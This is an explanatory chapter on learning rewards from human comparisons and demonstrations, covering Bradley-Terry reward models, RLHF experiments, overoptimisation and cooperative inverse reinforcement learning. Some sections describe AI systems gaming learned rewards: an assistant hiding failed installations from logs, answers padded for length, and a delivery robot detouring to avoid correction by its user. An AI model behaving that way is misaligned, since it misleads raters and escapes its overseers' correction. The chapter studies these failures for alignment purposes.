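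Observing the driver in a second town with well-chosen routes is the best of these remedies, as long as she is roughly noisily rational. If she can't be observed there, the easiest substitute is to ask her whether she would rather drive twelve clean minutes or five with two muddy stretches. Her answer is evidence about how she trades time against mud, which her old trips leave undetermined.

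## Learning a reward from comparisons

Asking the driver to choose between a clean twelve-minute drive and a muddy five-minute one is a simple example of learning a reward from comparisons. In general, a program produces pairs of behaviours, a person (the rater) says which in each pair is better, and supervised learning fits a reward model that gives the preferred behaviour the higher score.

### The Bradley-Terry model

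Most such reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If behaviours $i$ and $j$ have rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$, the rater prefers $i$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad\text{where}\qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives the noisily rational formula with two options. A lead of 1 gives a preference of 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. If a behaviour has many steps, its reward is the sum over the steps. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded judgements most probable, which means minimising

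$$L(\theta) = -\sum \log\sigma\big(r_\theta(\text{preferred}) - r_\theta(\text{rejected})\big).$$

Training on a judgement raises the preferred option's score relative to the other's, in proportion to one minus the probability the model assigned to that judgement. This factor is 0.05 for a judgement the model rated 95% likely and 0.95 for one it rated 5% likely.

Fitting a reward to comparisons takes much less computation than fitting one to demonstrations. The maximum-entropy model sums over every path, so each change to the reward means solving the task again. With a comparison, the sum has only two terms. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) also note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that fitting demonstrations requires knowing all the options the person had, whereas a comparison includes both options.

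For text, the reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal representation of the last token into a single number, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. During training, the model scores two responses to the same prompt, and training usually goes through the data only once to avoid overfitting.

The loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to all the model's scores doesn't change it. Since raters compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant, and a response that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another. The scale of the scores depends on the assumed noise, as it did for the driver's trips.

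For tasks with many steps, how much comparisons reveal about the reward depends on what raters compare. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a result by Skalse and co-workers that unlimited comparisons of complete behaviours determine every return up to one shared constant. That is enough to find the best policy, but it does not determine the reward of each step. For example, comparisons between whole trips could never rule out the commuter's shaped reward, with its bonus for reaching the bridge.

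Comparisons of short clips could rule out the shaped reward. The leg from the bridge to the office scores 10 higher than the leg from home to the bridge under her real reward, but only 0.5 higher under the shaped one. This works if raters judge a clip by what happens in it. If a rater sees her reach the bridge and thinks "she's nearly at work", the rater is judging her prospects, and the reward model will learn a bonus for reaching the bridge.

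### Backflips and Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the procedure works with neural networks and a practical amount of human effort. While a policy acts and trains on the current reward model, the program sends a rater pairs of one- to two-second clips, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far. The rater can pick a clip, call the two equal or decline to compare them. Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward networks and asked about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, although random pairs worked better on some tasks. They also assumed that 10% of answers were random, since people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

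On eight simulated robotics tasks, the program trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were more uneven on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. With simulated raters, which always chose the clip with the higher true reward, the program came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Beam Rider and Pong but not on Breakout or Space Invaders. Human comparisons usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. With human raters, the program never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The results with human raters come from single runs.

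Raters took three to five seconds per answer, for a total of between half an hour and five hours per task, and judged less than 1% of the program's experience. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that they rated themselves in under an hour. There is no score to check the result against, only a video. But the method is meant for tasks like this, because it isn't clear how anyone would write a reward for a backflip.

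Training on raters' judgements sometimes worked better than training on the true reward. In Enduro, a racing game, a program that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it learns little from the score. Raters favoured any progress towards overtaking, which in effect shaped the reward, and the program trained on their judgements beat the same algorithm trained on the score.

### Starting from demonstrations

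Raters can only compare what the program does, so if it never leaves the first room of a maze, they have nothing useful to judge. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues therefore trained the program to imitate an expert first, then continued with a reward learned from comparisons, while keeping the demonstrations in the training data (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018). They tested this on nine games, mostly with simulated raters. The table shows six of the games, with 6,800 comparisons each. For the last column, they also used automatic comparisons that ranked the expert's clips above the program's early ones.

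| Game | Expert's average score | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |

Demonstrations helped most in games that require long exploration. They hurt performance in Enduro, because the expert played badly and the program kept imitating the expert. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Ibarz and colleagues claimed superhuman scores only in Pong and Enduro, and by "superhuman" they meant better than this expert. In most of the other games, the program scored far below the expert.

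Human raters did worse than simulated ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because of shaping, where raters try to steer the program towards a goal. In Pong and Breakout, the rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the program sometimes earned more reward by letting the ball past to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater penalised deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the program became passive. Shaping had helped in Enduro, but it can easily create a reward that the program pursues instead of the goal.

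### Beyond the best demonstration

Comparisons between demonstrations can also let a program outperform the best demonstration. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced a method called T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train a reward network to give higher-ranked demonstrations a higher total reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning then optimises that reward without further human input.

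For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations by a partly trained program. Twelve demonstrations form only 66 pairs, so they cut the demonstrations into thousands of pairs of short clips and assumed that a clip from the better demonstration was the better clip. They hid the score from the network. In one version, they ranked the demonstrations by their true scores. In another, online workers watched pairs of videos, and the most common of six answers decided each pair.

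| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human judgements | Human judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

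T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games when given the true ranking, and in five when given human judgements. Imitation from the same demonstrations did worse than their average in every game. These results are the best of three training runs, and the demonstrations were weak, which left plenty of room for improvement. Ibarz and colleagues' expert demonstrations were 38 times better on average.

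T-REX can outperform its demonstrators because its reward network learns what distinguishes better demonstrations from worse ones. If the better players of Breakout destroy more bricks, the network can learn to reward destroying bricks, and a policy optimised for that reward can then destroy more than any demonstrator did. This assumes that whatever distinguishes the better demonstrations remains good beyond the range of the data.

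The driver's routes show how that can fail. Suppose she ranks A above B and B above C. The misleading weights fitted to her trips, 0.2 for minutes and −0.1 for mud, reproduce this ranking. But they give a clean 30-minute route a reward of 6, three times A's reward, while her real reward for it is −15. Like her trips, the ranking doesn't distinguish a preference for long routes from a preference for clean ones. Something similar happened in Pong, where the learned reward came to favour long games that nobody clearly won or lost.

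Brown and colleagues checked whether the learned reward extrapolated by comparing it with the true score on play much better than the demonstrations. The two agreed well in five games. They didn't agree well in Q\*bert, where T-REX scored highly by finding a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained. So the Q\*bert score, the most impressive in the table, isn't good evidence that the reward extrapolated. On a simulated four-legged robot, where the learned reward also matched the true one less well, T-REX travelled 7 units, while the best demonstration travelled 55.

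### Asking the driver

Comparisons are most useful when the questions separate things that the existing data confounds. The driver's trips determine only $w_2 - 2w_1$, where $w_1$ is the weight on minutes and $w_2$ the weight on mud. Asking her to compare A with B would yield the same quantity again. But suppose an observer asks about the two routes in the new town, D (12 clean minutes) and E (5 minutes with two muddy stretches), and she prefers E in 62% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a reward difference of $\log(0.62/0.38)$, or about 0.5. E's reward is $5w_1+2w_2$ and D's is $12w_1$, so there are now two equations:

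$$w_2 - 2w_1 = -0.5 \quad \text{(trips)},$$

$$2w_2 - 7w_1 = 0.5 \quad \text{(comparisons)}.$$

Substituting $w_2 = 2w_1 - 0.5$ into the second equation gives $-3w_1 - 1 = 0.5$. So $w_1 = -0.5$ and $w_2 = -1.5$, which are her hidden weights. With 1,000 trips and 100 comparisons, the typical error in the weight on minutes is about 0.07. In practice the observer should vary the questions, because she would remember her answer if asked the same one again.

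Combining the two equations assumes that she is equally noisy when driving and when answering. If she thinks more carefully about questions, so that her noise is half as large, she will choose E 73% of the time. The observer will then infer a difference of 1 and weights of −0.67 and −1.83, which imply that she would accept 2.75 extra minutes, not three, to avoid a muddy stretch. Her trips already give the difference between A and B, so asking her a few questions about them would reveal a mismatch. But a driver who claims to mind mud more than her driving suggests would also produce a mismatch, and those answers alone couldn't show which explanation was right.

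### Demonstrations or comparisons

Demonstrations should come first if a competent person can do the task and an agent is unlikely to succeed by chance. For Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations that amount to about 20 minutes of play at their frame rate. Labeling 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours at the 750 an hour they assumed, and comparisons alone made no progress on the game. The researchers report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance.

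Comparisons suit tasks that people can judge but not do, such as controlling a robot whose body is nothing like theirs, and tasks where the system should outperform its demonstrators. The raters still need some skill: the Enduro workers judged 59% of pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Good demonstrations rarely include failures, but a rater can say which of two failures is worse, or judge an option that nobody has tried. But a single comparison doesn't show how much better the preferred option is. A rater shown a clip worth 10 will prefer the other clip whether it is worth 11 or 100, and a model can learn the difference only from how often raters disagree or from comparisons with clips in between. For most tasks that people can do at least passably, it makes sense to collect a few demonstrations, train a program on them, and then have raters compare examples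 of what it does.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A reward model learns what looks good to raters, who may not see everything that matters. Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the rater sees. If a package is missing from the log, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed installation.

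Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failed installation is worth −2 if the log reports it and −3 if the assistant hides it, and that skipping the package is worth 0. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log conceals a failure values that log at −0.3. The rater therefore prefers a log that hides the failure to one that reports it, and would do so unless they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above two-thirds. More comparisons from the same rater would only reinforce this error in the reward model.

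Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which the system gives up real reward to make its work visible. They prove that if what happened fully determines the log, the policy that the learned reward prefers must do at least one of these, compared with a truly best policy that the learned reward underrates. Methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model have the same problem, because the fault is in the judgements.

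One reply is to model the rater's beliefs, so that a preference for a silent log counts as evidence about what the rater thought had happened. In four small tests with a simulated rater whose beliefs were known, this led to the best action in three, while the standard method failed in all four. Real people's beliefs are not known in this way. Even if they were, some rewards could remain undetermined, because raters can't express a preference between two outcomes that look identical to them. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining many cheap judgements with a few expensive ones by raters who see everything, which seems more practical.

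### Length and style

A preference for long output can arise in the same way. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation adds nothing to the log unless the assistant turns on detailed logging. The rater would rather not read the details, but also suspects that if nothing was logged, the assistant skipped the work. If the suspicion is strong enough, the assistant learns to produce long logs.

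Length can also stand in for quality, as minutes stood in for clean roads. If the longer of two answers is usually more accurate, a reward model can predict most judgements from length alone, and a program trained on it may pad its answers. The same could happen with a confident tone or neat formatting. As with the driver, the remedy is to collect comparisons that separate length from quality, such as a short correct answer against a long wrong one. This won't help if raters prefer the long wrong answer. They then need better instructions or more time to check.

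### When pooled preferences form a cycle

The Bradley-Terry model gives every option a single score, so if most people prefer X to Y and Y to Z, it implies that most prefer X to Z. But a group's preferences can form a cycle. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) imagine three equally common types of rater and three answers. One type always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another always prefers 1 to 3, and the last always prefers 3 to 2. Each type picks at random when comparing the other pairs. Across the whole group, 2 is preferred to 1, 1 to 3, and 3 to 2, each in two-thirds of judgements.

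No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best fit gives all three answers the same reward. If the type that prefers 2 to 1 is slightly rarer than the others, answer 1 gets a slightly higher reward. A policy that maximises this reward always gives answer 1, although answer 2 still wins almost two-thirds of its comparisons with answer 1.

Munos and colleagues propose training a model that takes both answers as input and predicts which one people prefer, then looking for a policy that no other policy beats:

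$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This is an equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to give the preferred answer. In the example, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time and wins exactly half its comparisons against any rival. If one type becomes slightly rarer, these shares change only slightly.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that a single policy can find the game's equilibrium by playing against itself. The policy produces several behaviours, a rater or a trained model compares them in pairs, and each behaviour's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Their guarantee applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, which is hard to use with large language models because storing those policies takes a lot of memory.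 In Munos and colleagues' algorithm, the final policy converges to an equilibrium of a version of the game that penalises moving far from the starting policy. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same kind of game to diffusion models, which generate images.

If a single reward explains all the comparisons, the equilibrium is the best policy for that reward, so in principle these methods lose nothing by allowing for cycles. How much they gain depends on how common strong cycles are among real raters, and the arguments for expecting such cycles come largely from psychology and voting theory. Giving each answer a third of the time is also an odd way to serve people who want different things. A program that knew which type of user was asking could learn a separate reward for each type and give everyone the answer they prefer.

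## Optimising the learned reward and learning it again

Once a reward model fits the human data, a system can train on it. Training changes the system's behaviour, which may become unlike anything in the data. The usual response is to ask people about the new behaviour, refit the reward model and continue training. This cycle can be seen as model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a model of its task from experience and chooses actions by optimising against that model. In this case, the program learns a model of the reward.

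### The reward as the learned part of the model

A model of a decision process has two parts, the transition rule and the reward. Model-based programs typically learn the transitions, and some also learn to predict the reward by training on the values that the task provides after each action. In reward learning, the task provides no such values. The transitions are either known, as in text generation, or easy to observe by trying an action, so the program only has to learn the reward.

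Let $J(\pi;r)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and let $D_i$ be the human judgements from round $i$. Round $k$ then computes

$$\hat r_k = \arg\max_r \log P(D_1,\dots,D_k\,|\,r), \qquad \pi_k = \arg\max_\pi J(\pi;\hat r_k).$$

People judge what $\pi_k$ does, and their answers become $D_{k+1}$.

| Step | Learning the transitions | Learning the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Run the policy and record which state follows each action | Run the policy and ask people to judge its behaviour |
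| Fit | Make the recorded next states as probable as possible | Make the recorded judgements as probable as possible |
| Optimise | Find a policy that does well under the predicted transitions | Find a policy that does well under the predicted reward |
| Correct | Run the new policy and record what actually happens | Ask people about the new policy's behaviour |
| Refit | Fit the transitions again with the new records | Fit the reward again with the new judgements |

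This is an interpretation, not standard terminology, and it applies only to the reward. Most systems optimise the reward with trial-and-error algorithms that never predict the next state, and engineers would call these algorithms model-free. AlphaZero needed neither column, because the rules of Go gave it both parts exactly.

*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this interpretation. It describes a common recipe for model-based learning, which is to fit a model, compute the best policy in it and repeat. One of the paper's algorithms updates both a reward and a transition model in every round, then improves the policy against both.

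Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, relate the loop to performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. There, a reward model is stable if refitting it to the behaviour it produced gives the same model. A known theorem guarantees fast convergence to a stable model, but only if small changes in the model cause small changes in behaviour. Wolf and colleagues point out that this condition generally fails, because a slightly different reward can have a very different best policy.

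### A shortcut across a flower bed

The invented driver's trips and answers together gave the right weights, −0.5 for each minute and −1.5 for each muddy stretch. Suppose a system optimising this reward finds a shortcut on the map, F, which takes 3 minutes, has two muddy stretches and crosses a flower bed. The learned reward of F is −4.5, which is better than A's −5, so the system takes F. But the driver hates damaging flower beds, and crossing one lowers her reward by 10, so F's true reward is −14.5. This never mattered before because none of her earlier routes crossed a flower bed.

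More data about the old routes couldn't have revealed the mistake, because the learned reward already predicts her choices among those routes as well as possible. In model-based reinforcement learning, this problem is called objective mismatch. The model is fitted to predict the data accurately, but its usefulness depends on how good a policy it leads to.

Let $\pi^*$ be the truly best policy and $\hat\pi$ the best policy under the learned reward $\hat r$. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ on $\hat r$,

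$$J(\pi^*;r)-J(\hat\pi;r) \le \big[J(\pi^*;r)-J(\pi^*;\hat r)\big]+\big[J(\hat\pi;\hat r)-J(\hat\pi;r)\big].$$

The first bracket is the amount by which the learned reward underrates the best policy, and the second is the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. For the driver these are 0 and 10, and the actual loss is 9.5. Optimisation tends to make the second bracket large, because the options with the highest learned reward are often ones the reward model overrates. Errors in the transition model have the same effect. A route planner whose map shows a bridge that doesn't exist will send cars to it if that seems to save time.

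The second bracket depends only on the new policy's behaviour, so it is useful to collect more data on that behaviour. If the observer asks about F, and the driver says she would drive up to 20 extra minutes to spare the flower bed, its penalty is 20 × 0.5 = 10. The corrected model gives F a reward of −14.5, and the system goes back to A.

Even a simple comparison could be enough to change the system's choice. Suppose the observer doesn't know whether she likes or dislikes driving over flower beds, and represents the penalty for it by a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10. If she says she prefers A to F, the average estimated penalty rises to about 8. F's estimated reward falls to between −12 and −13, so the system switches to A. This works only if the model has a term for flower beds. A model with terms only for minutes and mud would already give a 38% chance that she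 prefers A to F, and would treat her answer as noise.

### Staying close to known behaviour

Engineers can also limit the damage before anyone asks, by penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = E_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}\right].$$

If the starting policy $\pi_0$ takes A half the time and the trained policy always takes it, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. When training maximises the learned reward $\hat r$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence, the best policy for a single choice is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{\hat r/\beta}$.

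Suppose the starting policy imperfectly copies the driver, taking A on 50% of mornings, B on 31%, C on 18% and F on 1%.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Share of A | Share of F | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 1% | −5.33 | −5.43 |
| 1 | 65% | 2% | −5.20 | −5.41 |
| 0.3 | 81% | 9% | −5.02 | −5.87 |
| 0.1 | 25% | 75% | −4.63 | −12.10 |

As the penalty weakens, the learned reward keeps rising, but the true reward rises slightly and then collapses. Overoptimisation is this continued rise in the learned reward while the true reward falls. If the starting policy never took F, any penalty of this kind would rule F out completely, but it would also rule out a pleasant new road.

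Another precaution is to train several reward models and optimise their average or lowest score. If the data don't determine the penalty for flower beds, the models may score F differently, and optimising the lowest score is then the cautious choice. But if all the models have learned to ignore flower beds, they will all give F −4.5, and combining them won't help.

### How overoptimisation grows

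In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same pattern in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to compare pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the comparisons.

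They then optimised the smaller models in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the true score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and $\beta$ is no longer the penalty strength. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$ and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then found that it held up to $n=60{,}000$.

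Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping earlier, though this may depend on the training settings.

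Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the learned reward is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then half of any gain in the learned reward is a gain in the true reward, so the true score never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, which also caused the problem with the flower bed.

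Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's judgements as the standard.

The safe distance also depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as a choice among many responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the average gain is at most

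$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this limit and may well do harm. The limit also rises very slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97–99% of the variation in the best achievable gain when the labels had no noise, and about 95–96% when they did. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels. The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square-root formula. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses and didn't train a policy. Their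 theory also assumes that the choice of comparisons doesn't depend on what has already been learned about the rewards. Relearning in rounds violates this assumption, because the comparisons in later rounds involve behaviour that earlier answers helped to produce.

### Relearning in rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements. In iterated or online RLHF, people also judge responses from the latest policy, and the reward model is updated with those judgements. Similarly, raters judged new clips while the earlier Atari program of Christiano and colleagues trained. According to Wolf and colleagues, Bai and co-workers introduced the iterated approach for language models in 2022, because their reward model had been trained on too few high-scoring responses to score them reliably.

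Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what several rounds would achieve. Suppose each of $k$ rounds covers a distance of $d/k$, and a new reward model with the same constants guides each round. If the distances add up, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

The rounds therefore add $\beta d\log k$ to the gain. The second round contributes $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. Each reward model has to be accurate only near the policy that supplied its data.

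Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a fixed model with 7 billion supplied the labels in place of people. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They ran most versions eight times with different random seeds.

| Design choice | Options | Result |
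|---|---|---|
| Comparisons to train on | Newest only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all of them | All of them worked best |
| Reward to optimise | Newest model, average score, lowest score, or a model with averaged parameters | Little difference between the newest model and averaging with small models; average and lowest scores improved most with larger ones |
| Starting policy for each round | Original, latest, or a blend | The original was the most reliable |

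In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the versions that restarted from the original policy kept a positive score even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Later rounds had newer comparisons and more of them, and the results suggest that both helped. The version that used only the newest comparisons trained on the same amount of data each round, yet its fourth round was much better than its first, so fresh data helps by itself. Using all the comparisons worked better still, especially at divergences between 50 and 200, probably because there was more data.

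Continuing from the latest policy, as Gao and colleagues assumed in their prediction, was much less reliable. In the experiments, a policy that overoptimised early often failed to recover, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending policies helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting from the original policy avoids this problem, because the new policy trains on the improved reward without inheriting the earlier overoptimisation. However, it also discards any useful skills the previous policy had learned.

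### Errors that new data can't correct

A program that learns transitions can correct its predictions by observing what happens next. If it predicts that a car will stop in time and the car doesn't, the next recorded state shows the error. But no recorded state shows how much it matters that the car drove over a flower bed. Someone has to judge that, and they may make the same mistake as the reward model.

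If the driver judges F from a map that doesn't show the flower bed, she will prefer F to A in 62% of comparisons, the rate the faulty reward predicts. Asking her ten thousand such questions would make the observer more confident in the wrong answer, as with the raters who saw only the assistant's logs.

A good way to ask about F would therefore be to show her the route itself, or the damage afterwards. The experiments above can't show how often people miss such things, because the model that supplied the labels was right by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the gap between people's labels and what people actually want.

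### Repeating the loop on fixed demonstrations

Most inverse reinforcement learning runs its loop on a fixed set of demonstrations, which Ren and colleagues describe as a game between the reward and the policy,

$$\min_\pi\max_f\; J(\pi_E;f)-J(\pi;f),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $f$ is the reward, as in the adversarial methods.

New runs of the learner show what it does and where its actions lead, but they add no new judgement of whether the results are good. Suppose a clean bypass opens that takes four minutes, so its true reward is −2, and the reward model has a feature for using the bypass. None of the driver's old trips use it. If the learner tries it, the update lowers the feature's weight, because the learner uses the bypass more than the driver did. This continues until the learner stops using the best route available. With enough data and features, the loop converges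 on imitating the old trips.

Repeating the loop on fixed demonstrations can still help when the aim is to match the expert, because the learner can practise recovering from its own mistakes. But the learner has to solve the task again for each new reward, which can require a long search. A task with 20 successive choices between two options has more than a million possible paths, and only one of them may lead to the reward.

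Ren and colleagues show that the learner only has to do as well as the expert on average over the rewards it faces, rather than find the best policy for each one. If the true reward is among the candidates, and the reward updates do nearly as well as the best fixed reward in hindsight, the learned policies will, on average, do nearly as well as the expert under the true reward.

Hybrid inverse reinforcement learning mixes expert data into the learner's training, so the learner sees examples of good behaviour and explores less. The HyPE algorithm does this without a transition model. A second algorithm, HyPER, also learns a transition model and trains the learner inside it, starting from states the expert visited.

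In simulated walking tasks with 64 expert demonstrations and added random actions, HyPE and HyPER reached the expert's level faster than behaviour cloning, IQ-Learn and the other methods compared. HyPER used 150,000 simulator steps, while the methods without a transition model used a million. In a large maze, HyPER beat behaviour cloning, HyPE fell short of it, and the other interactive methods earned no reward. HyPE needed restarts from expert states to match behaviour cloning, and even then it took roughly ten times as many simulator steps as HyPER. HyPER learns both the reward and the transition model, but only the transition model is trained on new data.

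The loop gains new human evidence if the person keeps responding. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), the learner commits to a policy at the start of each episode, then acts alongside a partner who knows the shared reward. Each new policy puts the partner in a different situation, so the partner's response can reveal something about the reward that earlier behaviour didn't.

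### A reason to ask questions

A system that always optimises the single best-fitting reward has no reason to seek this kind of evidence. An essay on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, gives the example of a robot delivering a parcel. The robot assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting it at home and 40% to the office. Delivery to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0. Since home is more likely, the robot adopts a reward that values only home delivery.

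Now suppose that one route passes the user, who can correct the robot. There is a 40% chance that the user will send it to the office, which is worth nothing under the reward it has adopted, so passing the user lowers its expected reward from 1 to 0.6. If the robot can predict its own future behaviour, it will take a detour that lowers its reward by up to 0.4 to avoid the user. A robot that takes both possibilities into account would accept an equally large loss to find the user, because going straight home is worth 0.6 on average, while asking first is worth 1.

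The essay suggests two remedies. One is to teach the robot preferences about how it works, since the user would presumably object if it hid from them. The other is to treat what the user wants as a fixed but unknown fact, and to let all future observations count as evidence about it.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the second idea into a game. A human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a prior over the possible rewards and updates it as it watches the human act. Because the robot receives the human's actual reward, it benefits from learning more about what that reward is.

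The flower bed example shows how valuable this is. Suppose the system estimates a 60% chance that crossing the bed doesn't affect the driver's reward and a 40% chance that it lowers her reward by 10.

| What the system does | Average true reward on its current beliefs |
|---|---|
| Optimises the most likely reward and takes F | −8.5 |
| Optimises the average reward and takes A | −5.0 |
| Asks first, then takes F or A | −4.7 |

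Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that optimising the average reward is best once the robot can learn nothing more. In this example, doing so is enough to make the robot avoid the flower bed. An accurate answer from her adds another 0.3 to the reward every morning, equivalent to 36 seconds of driving. Over 200 mornings that adds up to two hours, so a question that takes her a minute is well worth asking.

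Computing the best way to play the game is much harder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this is equivalent to solving a single decision process in which the reward is a hidden part of the state. As *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, each choice in that process includes a rule giving the human's action for every possible reward. If the human has five possible actions and might want to cook any one of ten recipes, there are already $5^{10}$, or almost ten million, such rules.

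The game also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and only the person knows $\theta$. If $\theta=0.49$, the person earns most immediately by making two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that the two are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. This lowers the value of the person's items by 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

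The person should make two staples only if $2(1-\theta)+90(1-\theta)$ exceeds $1+50$, or $\theta$ is below 41/92 (about 0.446). An observer who assumes that people always act for immediate reward would misread the choice at $\theta = 0.49$ as exact indifference between paperclips and staples.

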